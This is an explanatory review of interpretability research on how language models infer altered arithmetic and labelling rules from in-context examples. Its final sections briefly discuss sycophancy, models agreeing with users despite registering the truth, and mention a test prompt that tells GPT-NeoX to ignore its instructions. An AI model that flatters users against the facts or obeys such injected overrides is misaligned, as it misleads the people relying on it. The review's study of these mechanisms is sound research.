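The formula contains products, so adding the vectors for a and b is not enough to compute it. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring both numbers to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark worked out these stages only for GPT-J, but found that the other two models also form a helix for the sum. They also cite work from 2024 which concludes that models do arithmetic with many separate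 heuristics in individual neurons rather than a single algorithm.

In the add-k task, the model could treat k as an ordinary second number. The three heads in layers 13 and 15 would bring k to the last position, as GPT-J's heads do for a and b, and feed-forward layers would then rotate the input x by k. The code for k and GPT-J's code for numbers share the periods 2, 5 and 10. They differ in their longer periods, but a period of 100 would be hard to detect with k no larger than 30. But Hu and colleagues traced k only as far as the heads' outputs and did not show how later layers add it to x.

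The code might also help explain why Gemma-2 does relatively well at off-by-k addition with even offsets and with 10 and −10, since adding these offsets leaves some or all of the waves for the units digit unchanged. However, Hu and colleagues did not study Gemma-2, and Qwen-2.5, which also splits numbers into digits, follows the code only partly.

### How the examples add up

A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so Hu and colleagues could calculate how much each token contributes to the six coordinates. They multiplied the head's attention to a token by the part of that token's transformed vector that lies in the six directions. Most of the signal comes from the answer tokens, which receive the most attention and contain the most information about k.

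One experiment tested what each answer contributes by using prompts whose examples disagree, such as one example that adds 3 and another that adds 12. The signal from each answer best matched that example's own difference, y − x. Earlier layers must therefore have already compared y with x at each answer. A head gathers these results, so it doesn't have to work out k from the whole set of examples.

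When all the examples have the same k and the signal from one is weak, the signals from the others tend to be strong. Hu and colleagues measured how strongly the vector at each of the five answers pointed in the direction for the correct k, over 100 prompts for each task, and calculated the correlation for each of the ten pairs of answers. For H15.2, the negative correlations add up to −2.01 on average and the positive ones to only 0.27.

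The total is much steadier as a result. If each signal has a variance of 1, the variance of their sum is:

5 + 2 × (−2.01 + 0.27) ≈ 1.5

Five independent signals would give 5. Hu and colleagues call this self-correction. In their account, if the head picks up an error from one example, later examples tend to push in the opposite direction and cancel it.

The correlations fit this account but don't establish it. Perhaps a clear early example makes the later answers less surprising, so that earlier layers write less about k at those positions. That would also produce negative correlations, without any error to correct. A more direct test would introduce an error into the signal from one example and check whether the later signals shift in the opposite direction. The pattern also varies between heads. It is weaker in H13.6, absent from the weakest of the three heads in Llama-3.2-3B, and clear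 in only one of the three heads in Qwen-2.5.

A later study examined how examples combine in tasks that map words to other words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, a different group from the one that developed path patching, worked mainly with the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. They extracted a function vector from each individual prompt instead of averaging over many. They also blocked the last token's attention to all but one example, which gave them a separate vector v for each example. They then approximated the full function vector as a weighted sum:

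full vector ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Every prompt in a batch had to use the same weights, so the researchers could not adjust them for each one. Even so, the average cosine similarity between the sum and the real function vector was at least 0.925, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Adding the sum to prompts without examples also restored most of the accuracy that adding the real vector restored.

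When Wang and colleagues ran a control test using single-example vectors from the wrong prompts, the similarity was often still between 0.80 and 0.85. Much of the similarity therefore comes from a direction that all prompts for the same task share, and only the rest reflects the particular examples. Another control, which scrambled the vectors' coordinates, brought the similarity close to zero.

Earlier examples can change how much weight a later one gets in the weighted sum. Wang and colleagues tested this with ambiguous examples. In a task that puts verbs into the past tense, "let → let" could also mean "repeat the word", while "make → made" rules that out. In prompts with five examples, the two clear ones had weights of 0.39 and 0.50, and the three ambiguous ones had 0.21, 0.07 and −0.01. When the researchers stopped the examples from exchanging information, the largest weight went to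 the last example, which was ambiguous.

Most of this effect comes from where the heads attend. In prompts where three of the ten examples were clear, the share of attention on those three rose from 32% to 61% once the examples could exchange information.

The same thing could happen in off-by-one addition, where "2+2=5" also fits a rule based on doubling but "3+2=6" does not. Wang and colleagues did not test arithmetic, but if the finding carries over, "3+2=6" should have more influence on the answer. In add-k, every correct example identifies k, so this ambiguity doesn't arise as long as the model has identified the task as adding a constant.

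The wave code also suggests that examples that disagree could produce a vector that isn't a proper code for any number, if their signals simply add up. For example, equal signals for 3 and 5 average to the direction of 4 on the ten-position dial, but the period-2 wave still indicates an odd number because 3 and 5 are both odd.

### Are function induction heads FV heads?

Like FV heads, FI heads read the example answers, and their combined outputs make a model perform the task in a prompt that doesn't demonstrate it. But in Llama-2, Ye and colleagues found no overlap between their six FI heads and the ten highest-scoring FV heads reported by Todd and colleagues. The FI heads are in layers 29 to 31, and the ten FV heads are in layers 9 to 16.

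Llama-2 is a poor model for this comparison because it can barely do one-digit off-by-one addition. Ye and colleagues also compared only ten FV heads, although Todd and colleagues used twenty for this model. A longer list might include some heads in common, but the top ten would still all be in the first 17 of 32 layers.

Llama-3 offers a better comparison, with heads that carry an added number in both tasks.

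| Model | Task | Heads | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (base) | many simple tasks | ten highest-scoring FV heads | 9–16 |
| Llama-2 (base) | off-by-one addition | six FI heads | 29–31 |
| Llama-3 (instruct) | add-k | H13.6, H15.1, H15.2 | 13–15 |
| Llama-3 (base) | off-by-one addition | H23.13, H23.15, H26.2 | 23–26 |

Hu and colleagues used the instruct version of Llama-3, and Ye and colleagues used the base version. The instruct version's extra training is a less likely explanation for the different heads than the difference between the tasks, because Hu and colleagues found the same three heads in both versions of Llama-3.2-3B.

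Ye and colleagues suggest that FI heads are a special case of FV heads that become active only in multi-step tasks, when late layers carry out the late steps, such as adding 1.

The positions of the layers are roughly consistent with this. If Llama-3's 32 layers divide the work in the same proportions as GPT-J's 28, heads in about layers 10 to 16 bring the numbers to the last position, and feed-forward layers 16 to 21 compute the sum. The three add-k heads would then supply k just before the addition, and the FI heads would supply the +1 just after it. In Gemma-2, the logit lens also shows the effect of the altered answers only after about layer 25, where the first FI head is. But the layer ranges for Llama-3 are a rough projection from GPT-J, and the logit lens may miss earlier steps.

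Arithmetic alone doesn't require the +1 to come last. Once a model knows that it should add one, it could turn 3+3 into 4+3 before computing the sum. The delay makes more sense as part of working out the offset from the examples:

add-k: k = y − x

off-by-k addition: k = c − (a + b)

In add-k, both x and y are in the prompt, so the model can compare them early. In off-by-k addition, the model has to compute a + b before it can tell how far off the example's answer, c, is. If the function induction hypothesis is right, the PT heads pass on this comparison, and the FI heads can read it only after that. In Llama-3, the PT heads are in layers 21 to 24, just after the layers where the sum should appear. On this view, inferring the extra step, more than applying it, has to wait for the first sum.

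Differences in method could also explain part of the gap. Hu and colleagues inserted all the head outputs a third of the way through the model, so their search is more likely to find heads whose outputs still work when inserted that early. An output from layer 23 or 26 may be useful only to the last few layers. Path patching from the final logits starts with heads that affect the answer fairly directly, which tend to be in late layers.

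However, neither method seems to explain the whole difference. Todd and colleagues scored each head in its own layer and still found mostly early and middle heads. In Gemma-2, ordinary activation patching, which includes indirect effects, also pointed to late FI heads.

Neither group ran the clearest test, which would use one version of Llama-3 for both tasks. If the explanation is right, disabling the three add-k heads should do little harm to the +1 in off-by-one addition, and disabling the FI heads should do little harm to add-k.

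It may also be more useful to classify heads by what they write than by how much they matter. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, point out that disabling a head shows how much it contributes, but not how. They divided the heads of Llama-3 (8B) and other models into two types, mostly on text classification tasks. Task-recognition heads push the output towards the set of possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative", while task-learning heads push it towards the correct label.

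The results on add-k suggest a similar division. Thirty of the 33 heads can perform their function with the same output for every k, like a task-recognition head that signals only what kind of answer to give. The other three determine which number the answer should be.

### Does the vector change with the format?

Hu and colleagues used arrows in their prompts, while Ye and colleagues used plus and equals signs. This difference matters for the comparison if function vectors depend on prompt format, but Todd and colleagues had found them fairly robust to it. Across 20 templates with different prefixes and separators, adding function vectors to GPT-J raised average accuracy on prompts without examples from 6.2% to 40.0%.

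Larger changes in format have a much greater effect. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested seven relations between words, such as opposites and plurals, in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models. They presented each relation as open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the function vectors from open questions were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice questions.

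The vectors also carried traces of their source examples' format into new prompts. In one case, the researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 (70B) give the opposite of "salty". A vector from English examples made "sweet" 56 percentage points more likely. A vector from French examples made the beginnings of French words more likely instead, and one from multiple-choice questions made an opening bracket 53 points more likely.

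Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts involved the same relation, whatever the format. They called the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. In the "salty" example, concept vectors from all three formats made "sweet" more likely by 35 to 54 points.

The heads behind concept vectors are mostly different from FV heads, though they are in similar layers. In all four models, the top five heads of each type did not overlap. Concept vectors usually had weaker effects than function vectors. They could strengthen a task that was already present, but did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the relation.

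However, the format seems to affect what the FV heads write more than which heads are involved. When Opiełka and colleagues moved activations from one format to another, the same FV heads still had the largest effects. The choice between arrows and equals signs is therefore less likely to explain why add-k and off-by-one addition depend on different heads in Llama-3.

None of the seven relations involves numbers, so it remains unclear whether a model would encode k = 7 the same way after an arrow as after an equals sign. The FI heads' outputs do work across at least a small change of format, since they still produced the +1 pattern in prompts such as "2=2, 3=".

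## Does the model use the same heads for other tasks?

Ye and colleagues found the six FI heads using a single task, off-by-one addition on one-digit numbers. To test whether Gemma-2 relies on the same heads for other tasks, they built four more pairs of tasks. Each pair has an ordinary version and an altered version, in which the examples apply an unstated extra step to the usual answer.

| Altered task | Usual step | Usual answer | Altered answer |
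|---|---|---|---|
| Off-by-two addition | add | 4+3=7 | 4+3=9 |
| Shifted multiple choice | pick the right option | (A) | (B) |
| Caesar cipher | copy the letter | c → c | c → e |
| Base-8 addition | add in base 10 | 25+16=41 | 25+16=43 |

Off-by-two addition changes only the size of the shift. The multiple-choice questions come from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and the examples shift every answer by one letter, so if the correct option is A, the answer given is B. A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places away in the alphabet, wrapping from z to a. The main version here shifts single letters by two places. Wu and colleagues used base-8 addition as one of their tasks to separate calculation from recall, but here the prompt doesn't mention the base, so the model has to work out the rule from 32 examples, compared with 16 for the other three tasks.

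The usual steps have little in common, because answering an exam question requires recalling facts, while copying a letter is very simple. If the same heads matter in both tasks, they probably don't carry out the usual step.

For the multiple-choice task, Ye and colleagues used only six subjects, including marketing, sociology and US foreign policy, in which Gemma-2 gets 90% of the questions right with five ordinary examples. In harder subjects, the model could pick B by mistake when the right option is A, which would look like a successful shift.

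### Removing the heads

Ye and colleagues disabled the six heads as they had in off-by-one addition, by replacing their outputs with those from the matching ordinary prompts. Accuracy fell on all four altered tasks, and the model gave the ordinary answer more often, in many cases about as often as it does with ordinary examples. Without these heads, Gemma-2 can still add, copy letters and answer exam questions, but it mostly stops making the extra change.

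The loss was less complete for letters than for numbers. Accuracy on off-by-one addition had fallen from 86% to 0%, but Gemma-2 still got 36% of the cipher letters right and 12% of the shifted questions in high school government and politics, the main subject. If Gemma-2 picks the wrong answer to a tenth of the questions, and a third of those answers happen to be the letter after the correct one, such mistakes account for only about three of the 12 points.

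Ye and colleagues also removed H24.9, H28.6 and H32.4, the three weaker heads that help produce the +1. With all nine heads removed, accuracy dropped to nearly zero on the shifted questions and to 0% on the cipher. They suggest the three heads may specialise in letters more than numbers.

This comparison can't show that the three weaker heads matter more for the cipher than for addition. Removing the first six heads already reduces accuracy on off-by-one addition to 0%, so removing three more can't lower it further. A fairer test would remove only the three weaker heads and compare how much accuracy drops on each task.

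The replacement outputs may also push the model towards copying, because the examples in an ordinary cipher prompt show letters being copied. Ye and colleagues checked for this in off-by-one addition by setting the heads' outputs to zero, but they report no such check for the other tasks.

### Shifts that Gemma-2 cannot do

Ye and colleagues tested the cipher with all 25 shifts from −12 to 13, excluding 0. Gemma-2 did well enough to study on only six: −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 13. It also did poorly at encoding several letters at once, so the experiments use single letters. It could answer the shifted questions in only some of the six subjects. Wherever Gemma-2 could do a task, removing the FI heads lowered its accuracy.

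Success with small offsets fits the results on off-by-k addition, where accuracy also falls as the offset grows. The exception is a shift of 13 places, known as ROT13, which is by far the best-known version of the cipher because people have long used it online to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. Gemma-2 may therefore have memorized the letter pairs in training instead of counting 13 places. If so, the FI heads can't be adding 13. They might instead indicate which memorized cipher to use, which would make them more like the function-vector heads of Todd and colleagues, but nobody has tested this.

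The cipher also casts some doubt on the suggestion that FI heads become active only in multi-step tasks. "c → e" has the same form as "5→8" in the add-k task that Hu and colleagues studied. In both, the model can compare the two sides of each example directly, without first working out a sum. Yet the FI heads that Gemma-2 needs for the cipher are in the second half of the model, whereas the add-k heads in Llama-3 are in the first half.

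Gemma-2 may copy the letter by default and then shift it, which would make the cipher a two-step task in practice. Or FI heads may also take part in one-step tasks. Running the cipher and add-k in the same model would help decide between these explanations.

### Base-8 addition in three cases

Base 8 uses only the digits 0 to 7, so a column carries when it reaches 8. A carry from the last column takes 8 away from it and adds 1 to the column before it, which raises the written number by 10 − 8 = 2. If only the last column carries, the base-8 answer looks like the ordinary sum plus 2.

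If both columns carry in base 8, the difference is 22. For example, 57+36 is 93 in base 10 and 115 in base 8. Ye and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that models may treat base-8 addition as "adding 22 to the sum". They excluded such problems from their own test by using only those whose answers have two digits in both bases. The three remaining cases depend on the sum of the last digits.

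| Case | Sum of the last digits | Problem | Base 10 | Base 8 | Digits that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 or less | 60+16 | 76 | 76 | none |
| 2 | 8 or 9 | 13+35 | 48 | 50 | both |
| 3 | 10 or more | 25+16 | 41 | 43 | last only |

Cases 2 and 3 would require the same +2 in a model with whole-number tokens, but Gemma-2 writes its answers digit by digit, so the same correction requires different changes to the digits. For 13+35, it has to write 5 instead of 4 before it has written the last digit, and then 0 instead of 8. For 25+16, it has to keep the 4 and change only the 1 to a 3. In case 1, it has to detect that no correction is needed.

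Ye and colleagues tested 100 prompts for each case and compared each digit with the ordinary sum. The right behaviour is in bold.

| Case | Changed neither digit | Changed only the last | Changed only the first | Changed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **93** | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 68 | 0 | 16 | **16** |
| 3 | 83 | **14** | 0 | 0 |

In case 1, Gemma-2 made an unnecessary change 7% of the time. The change was missing or incomplete in 84% of the answers in case 2, and missing in 83% in case 3. The published counts for case 3 cover only 97 of the 100 answers and list 14 with the right change, so the failure rate could be as high as 86%.

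Ye and colleagues describe these errors as over-generalisation in case 1 and under-generalisation in the other two. Under-generalisation is the much larger problem. In case 2, the ordinary sum always ends in 8 or 9. Neither digit exists in base 8, so neither should appear in the examples, and a person might notice their absence without understanding the rule. Gemma-2 still left the 8 or 9 in place in 84 of the 100 answers.

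Raising the first digit seems to be less difficult than one might expect. Gemma-2 raised it in 32 of the 100 answers in case 2, but changed the last digit too in only half of those. Answering 13+35 with 58, for example, would be an error because it raises the first digit of 48 but leaves the last digit unchanged.

Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma-2 can infer a simple +2 to some extent but struggles when the +2 applies only under certain conditions. They also suggest that base-8 addition has three steps if working out the condition counts as a separate step. The model would then have to infer two steps from the examples, while off-by-one addition requires it to infer only one.

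Removing the six FI heads made Gemma-2 give the ordinary sum on all 300 prompts. The heads are therefore necessary for its mistaken changes to the sum as well as its correct ones. Accuracy rose from 93% to 100% in case 1 and fell from 16% and 14% to zero in cases 2 and 3.

### How accuracy can hide a shortcut

A single accuracy figure for base 8 would hide most of these failures, because a model that uses ordinary base-10 addition gets every problem in case 1 right. If each last digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7, then 36 of the 64 possible pairs belong to case 1, 13 to case 2 and 15 to case 3, so ordinary addition would score about 56%.

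On the same assumption, the error rates in the table give Gemma-2 an overall score of about 59%. This is only three points more than it would get by learning nothing from the examples, because its unnecessary changes in case 1 cancel more than half of its gains in the other two cases. The mix of problems in the main test may have been different, since Ye and colleagues drew new prompts for the error analysis. They were aware that the model could score points without learning from the examples, and their charts for base-k addition mark the score it gets with ordinary examples so readers can see how much the altered examples add.

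The other altered tasks don't have this weakness, because their ordinary and altered answers always differ. Base-8 addition is the most realistic of the arithmetic tasks, but accuracy alone is a less reliable sign of success on it than on the others.

Ye and colleagues also tested bases 6, 7 and 9, which raises the same issue. A carry in base 9 raises the written number by one, so base-9 addition is off-by-one addition that applies only to problems with a carry. In base 6, a carry raises the number by four. A model that is worse at larger offsets should therefore do worse in base 6 than in base 9, even if it has learned neither base.

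### Successor heads

All of these tasks involve moving along a sequence, so successor heads, which map an item to the next one (such as Monday to Tuesday), are natural candidates for reuse. *Successor Heads* reports them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. It also tests Pythia-1.4B on 64 passages containing numbered lists, footnote markers and similar sequences. In every passage, removing the direct contribution of head H12.0 hurt the prediction of the correct next item more than removing that of any other head.

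One head can handle many sequences partly because the model represents their items in similar ways. To show this, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the last digit of a number from the model's internal vector for it. They applied the probe to 102 items not written in digits, such as months, number words and Roman numerals. It correctly identified the last digit of the item's position in its sequence for 94 of them.

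They could also edit these vectors. When they replaced the component for 5 in the vector for "fifth" with the one for 7, the successor head favoured "eighth". The same method did not work for days of the week or letters of the alphabet, so a model may not represent positions in the alphabet in the same way as numbers. A shift of two letters and a shift of two digits may therefore be different operations inside Gemma-2.

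Successor heads also strongly favour later items in a sequence over earlier ones. Gemma-2's FI heads, in contrast, help with backward shifts as well as forward ones, in both addition and the cipher.

Continuing even an ordinary sequence takes more than a successor head. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, found that GPT-2 small uses a shared group of heads to continue sequences of numerals, number words and months. In their account, early heads detect which words belong to the sequence, a later one passes this information to the end of the prompt, and H9.1 attends to the most recent item and promotes the next one. Removing H9.1 from the circuit cut performance by 28% to 43%, depending on the task. Removing the feed-forward layer next to it cut performance by more than 90%, and they think this layer is mainly responsible for finding the next item.

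No one appears to have tested whether any FI heads are also successor heads. Lan and colleagues name H20.17 as a successor head in Llama-2, and that model's FI heads are all in much later layers, but this comparison covers only one successor head in one model. Researchers could test the question properly with fairly little effort by running the weight-based calculation from *Successor Heads* on each FI head.

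Comparing where the heads attend would be less reliable. FI heads attend to the example answers, while successor heads typically attend to the current item. But *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) searched for successor heads by their attention in three models with about 1 billion active parameters, all of which continue sequences correctly 76% to 81% of the time. In two of the models, the leading candidates put at least 78% of their attention on the current item. In Pythia 1B, the leading candidate put 91% on the previous token and 7% on the current one.

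### Do the heads compute the same thing in each task?

The experiments support a narrower claim than the one in Ye and colleagues' conference slides, that "the circuit is reused in many more tasks". In the shifted questions, the cipher, and base-8 addition, Ye and colleagues removed only the FI heads. They removed the PT heads in off-by-one and off-by-two addition, but report no such test with letters. They tested these other tasks only in Gemma-2, although they had found FI heads in three other models.

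The tests show that Gemma-2 needs the FI heads to change its usual answer by a small amount, even across tasks where it reaches that answer in very different ways. But two tasks can need the same head for different reasons. For example, the successor head in Pythia-1.4B continues sequences, but it also helps form acronyms. It can attend to "Defense" and make "OSD" more likely. In one measurement on ordinary text, continuing sequences accounted for 33% of the head's benefit and acronyms for 11%. Removing the head would harm both abilities, even though forming an acronym doesn't involve counting.

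The FI heads could have a similar mixture of roles. Some, such as H24.9 and H32.1, make the ordinary sum less likely at every offset that Ye and colleagues examined. Heads that only made the usual answer less likely would be useful in any task where the examples contradict that answer. Removing them would restore the usual answer in all four tasks, even if the information about how far to shift came from somewhere else in each task.

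*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* acknowledges a similar ambiguity in its comparison of two tasks. Both tasks required yes-or-no answers, so the components they shared might have combined the evidence or only prepared the answer. The paper also warns that researchers should not assume, in a new setting, either that components are reused or that they aren't.

A task that alters the answers without shifting them would help separate these roles. Its examples could, for instance, always swap option A with D and B with C. If removing the FI heads also restored the usual answers on this task, the heads would probably be doing something more general than shifting.

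The evidence of reuse is stronger for a different circuit. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 medium. In Wang and colleagues' task, the model has to supply the right name to complete a sentence about two people. In the other, it is given a list of three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of one of them. They searched for the circuit behind each task separately and found that 25 of the 32 most important heads, or 78%, were the same. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, and later heads copy the answer from the text.

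Circuits for different tasks can overlap much less than this. Merullo and colleagues point out that a known circuit for choosing a year later than a given one shares essentially no heads with the name circuit in GPT-2 small. But Li and Subramani found circuits for different tasks that had 56% of their components in common, which makes an overlap of 78% less striking. Ye and colleagues did not run a new search on the shifted questions or the cipher, so there is no comparable figure for function induction.

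Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the shared heads interact in the same way in both tasks. The name circuit contains three inhibition heads, which steer the later copying heads away from the wrong name. These inhibition heads are also active in the colour task, but there they respond to right and wrong colours alike and slightly harm the result. The researchers forced them to focus on the two wrong colours. They did the same with a fourth head, which directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The copying heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as the researchers had expected from the name circuit.

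The researchers had to know the right answer to do this, so it tests the explanation and is not a way to improve the model. But it provides evidence they couldn't get by removing heads, because they used what they had learned from one task to predict how parts of the model would affect one another in another task. It also shows that a head can be active in a task without being useful for it.

A comparable test for function induction would record the FI heads' outputs on off-by-two addition and add them to a cipher prompt whose examples only copy letters. If the heads write the same "+2" for digits and letters, the model should start to answer "e" after "c". If they only suppress the usual answer, the model should become less likely to answer "c" but show no particular preference for "e". Ye and colleagues have already moved the heads' outputs from off-by-one addition into simpler number prompts,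 so the experiment would need no new methods.

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar transfer. Each prompt gave a model examples of descriptions matched to words, then a new description to match, such as "Earth's natural satellite" for "moon". The researchers took the difference between the model's internal states for two descriptions under one set of examples and converted it to fit the model's states under another set. They then measured whether the converted difference moved the answer from one word towards the other. They conclude that the relations between concepts persist when the examples change, and that the model's predictions depend on these relations. The task stayed the same in their experiment, but moving a shift from digits to letters would change it.

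Even if the FI heads write the same shift in all four tasks, they may not be able to carry other kinds of function. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested how well the ability to infer altered maths rules transfers between rules. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 (7B) further on eight kinds of altered rule at a time and tested it on a ninth. Performance fell by 25.5% on one unseen rule and rose by only 0.4% on another. They conclude that the model succeeds on a new rule only if the rule is exceptionally simple.

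This is only indirect evidence about function induction, because the researchers did not examine the model's internals and further training may harm an existing ability. But adding a constant is about as simple as a rule can be, and Gemma-2 already has trouble in base 8, where it must add the constant only some of the time.

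## Does the same mechanism make models repeat false answers?

"2+2=5" can be an example of a rule to infer or a false statement to resist, and a prompt that contains only sums doesn't show which is intended. Ye and colleagues count 7 as the right answer to "3+3=" because they are testing whether a model can infer a new rule. The same answer would be an error for someone who had pasted in a badly marked worksheet and wanted the real sum.

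Ye and colleagues took much of their motivation from research on the second kind of case. The study closest to theirs is *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), which asks why models imitate wrong answers in a prompt when they can often answer correctly without them.

### Wrong labels in text classification

Halawi and colleagues used 14 datasets in which a model labels a text, for example with the topic of a news article or the sentiment of a review. They added a toy dataset in which the model sorts objects such as "onions" and "hockey" into plants, sports and animals. They tested eleven models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, including GPT-J, Llama-2 (7B) and three models further trained to follow instructions.

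In the main condition, every example had a wrong label, but the errors were consistent. If one business story had the label "Sci/Tech", so did all the others. With 40 such examples, GPT-J's accuracy on the true labels was 28 percentage points lower than with 40 correct ones. The model was at least partly following the altered pattern. On datasets with more than two labels, it chose the label that fitted this pattern twice as often as it had without examples.

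Compared with correct examples, random labels lowered accuracy by 15 points, and a mixture of half correct and half altered labels lowered it by 12. Random labels contain no rule, so the 15-point loss can't be a sign that the model had learned one. But correct examples help the model, so some of that loss may come from the absence of this help rather than from harm caused by the random labels.

Other researchers have scored the same kind of test by counting the swapped label as correct. By that measure, all the models covered in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) learn the task from examples. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models can't flip their labels. In its tests, they gave the swapped label for 51.6% of the reviews in one dataset and 52.6% in another. With two possible labels, that is close to chance, so the examples seem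 to have disrupted the usual answers without establishing the new rule.

Stating the rule makes clear what the user wants. In *MatheMagic*, Qwen2.5 (72B) answered 51.3% of altered arithmetic questions correctly after 512 examples, but 81.7% when given the rule and no examples. Uncertainty about whether to follow the examples may explain some of this gap, though the difficulty of working out the rule is a more obvious reason.

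### The layer where predictions part

Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to measure accuracy after each layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and wrong examples. After what they call the critical layer, accuracy kept rising with correct examples but fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, this split came between layers 13 and 14, about halfway through the model, on all but two datasets. With wrong examples, the prediction after layer 16 was more accurate than the final answer on all but one dataset. They named this pattern overthinking.

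To find out which components cause it, they set the outputs of late components to zero. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, when the examples are consistently wrong.

| Model | Full model | Without late heads | Without late feed-forward layers | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |

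In GPT-J, the late attention heads account for nearly the whole effect, and removing them lowers performance by only about one point when the examples are correct. In GPT-NeoX, the largest of the eleven models, removing the late layers entirely improves performance by less than a point, so there is little effect to explain.

Halawi and colleagues tested whether models treat wrong labels as arbitrary new names for the classes by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in one sentiment dataset. GPT-J's intermediate layers then no longer did better than chance. Their earlier success had depended on the ordinary meaning of the labels, which suggests that the model first moves towards the true answer and later away from it.

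### False induction heads

Halawi and colleagues suspected that some late heads find earlier examples of the same class and copy their wrong labels. In the toy dataset, such a head would attend from "beet" to the label "sport" that follows "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". They called these false induction heads and scored every head by how much more it attended to the labels of same-class examples than to other labels.

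They then set the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads, to zero. This reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples by an average of 38.9% across the 14 datasets, while removing five random heads barely helped. With random labels, the gap shrank by 31.5%. Accuracy with correct examples fell by only 1.3 points on average, but by 6 points on a hate speech dataset.

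The five heads also raised the logit of the wrong label by 6.5 more than that of the right one, compared with an average of −0.04 for 100 random sets of five heads. Halawi and colleagues chose the heads using only the toy dataset, so the heads' effect on real datasets is good evidence that they serve a general purpose. But setting them to zero left most of the gap. The researchers suggest that they may have missed other components, or that zeroing the heads may itself have harmed the model.

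### Copying a label and computing a number

Ye and colleagues also apply their formula z = f(g(x)) to the work of Halawi and colleagues. In the news task, g assigns the true topic and f replaces it with another. For example, f replaces business with Sci/Tech, and Sci/Tech with world news.

The swap works like a lookup table with one entry per topic. If the prompt contains a business story labelled "Sci/Tech", a head can find it and copy the label for the next business story, so no part of the model has to represent f as a whole. The swaps Halawi and colleagues used run in a cycle, like a shift from A to B to C. But news topics have no natural order, so a model couldn't work out the new label for a topic missing from the examples. The +1 rule, by contrast, requires the model to compute its answer.

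A false induction head also has to pick out examples of the right class, which a function induction (FI) head doesn't need to do.

Ye and colleagues explain more about how their heads work. They traced where the FI heads get their information and measured what each one writes. Removing these heads eliminated the behaviour, while removing the heads that Halawi and colleagues found reduced the effect by two fifths. Halawi and colleagues cover more models and a lot more ordinary text, and only they tested examples with no consistent rule.

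The same heads are probably not responsible in both cases. Both studies include Llama-2, where the accuracy gap on the classification tasks first reaches half its final size between layers 13 and 17. Halawi and colleagues call this point the critical layer. Llama-2's FI heads are in layers 29 to 31, so they can't have caused the first half of the gap. They could still contribute to the rest, but neither study tested them on wrong labels.

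### The cost of removing the heads

The reason to remove false induction heads is that prompts often contain mistakes, which a model may imitate. Halawi and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced programmer whose insecure code leads a model to write more insecure code. If a few heads are largely responsible for this imitation and do little else, disabling them would make the model more reliable.

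Ye and colleagues reply that removing either kind of head could harm useful abilities, because the FI heads also help Gemma-2 with the Caesar cipher and base-8 addition. This is direct evidence only about FI heads, and nobody appears to have tested whether GPT-J's five false induction heads support similar tasks.

The objection applies to those five heads for a simpler reason, though. A user may relabel examples on purpose, for example to sort messages into categories with unusual names. For that user, the 38.9% improvement is a loss, because the model follows the wrong labels less closely. Halawi and colleagues measured the side effects with correct examples, which don't cover this case.

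A less invasive option is to leave the heads in place and watch for disagreement between the middle layers and the final answer. In a preliminary test, Halawi and colleagues found such disagreement when a prompt told GPT-NeoX to ignore its instructions and output "NONE". But off-by-one addition also produces it, because the logit lens ranks the ordinary sum above the off-by-one answer until late in the model. Disagreement might therefore show that the prompt has changed the answer without showing whether the user wanted that.

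### Does a user's opinion act like a function?

Ye and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism may explain sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, and changes in models' stated beliefs during long conversations. They write that models may infer "belief-modifying functions" from the context, but they present this as a hypothesis and did not test it.

In the formula, g(x) would be the answer the model would give on its own, and f would be the change the context calls for. For the comparison to be a close one, the model should form its own answer before changing it, and the change should carry over to new questions. Many tests of sycophancy can't show that the change carries over, because when a user says "I believe the answer is (B)" and the model answers B, it may only have copied the B.

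Some evidence suggests that models do register the truth. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that many of the heads most active when a model judges a false statement are also most active when a user asserts one. Disabling these shared heads in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 raised its rate of sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy in judging facts.

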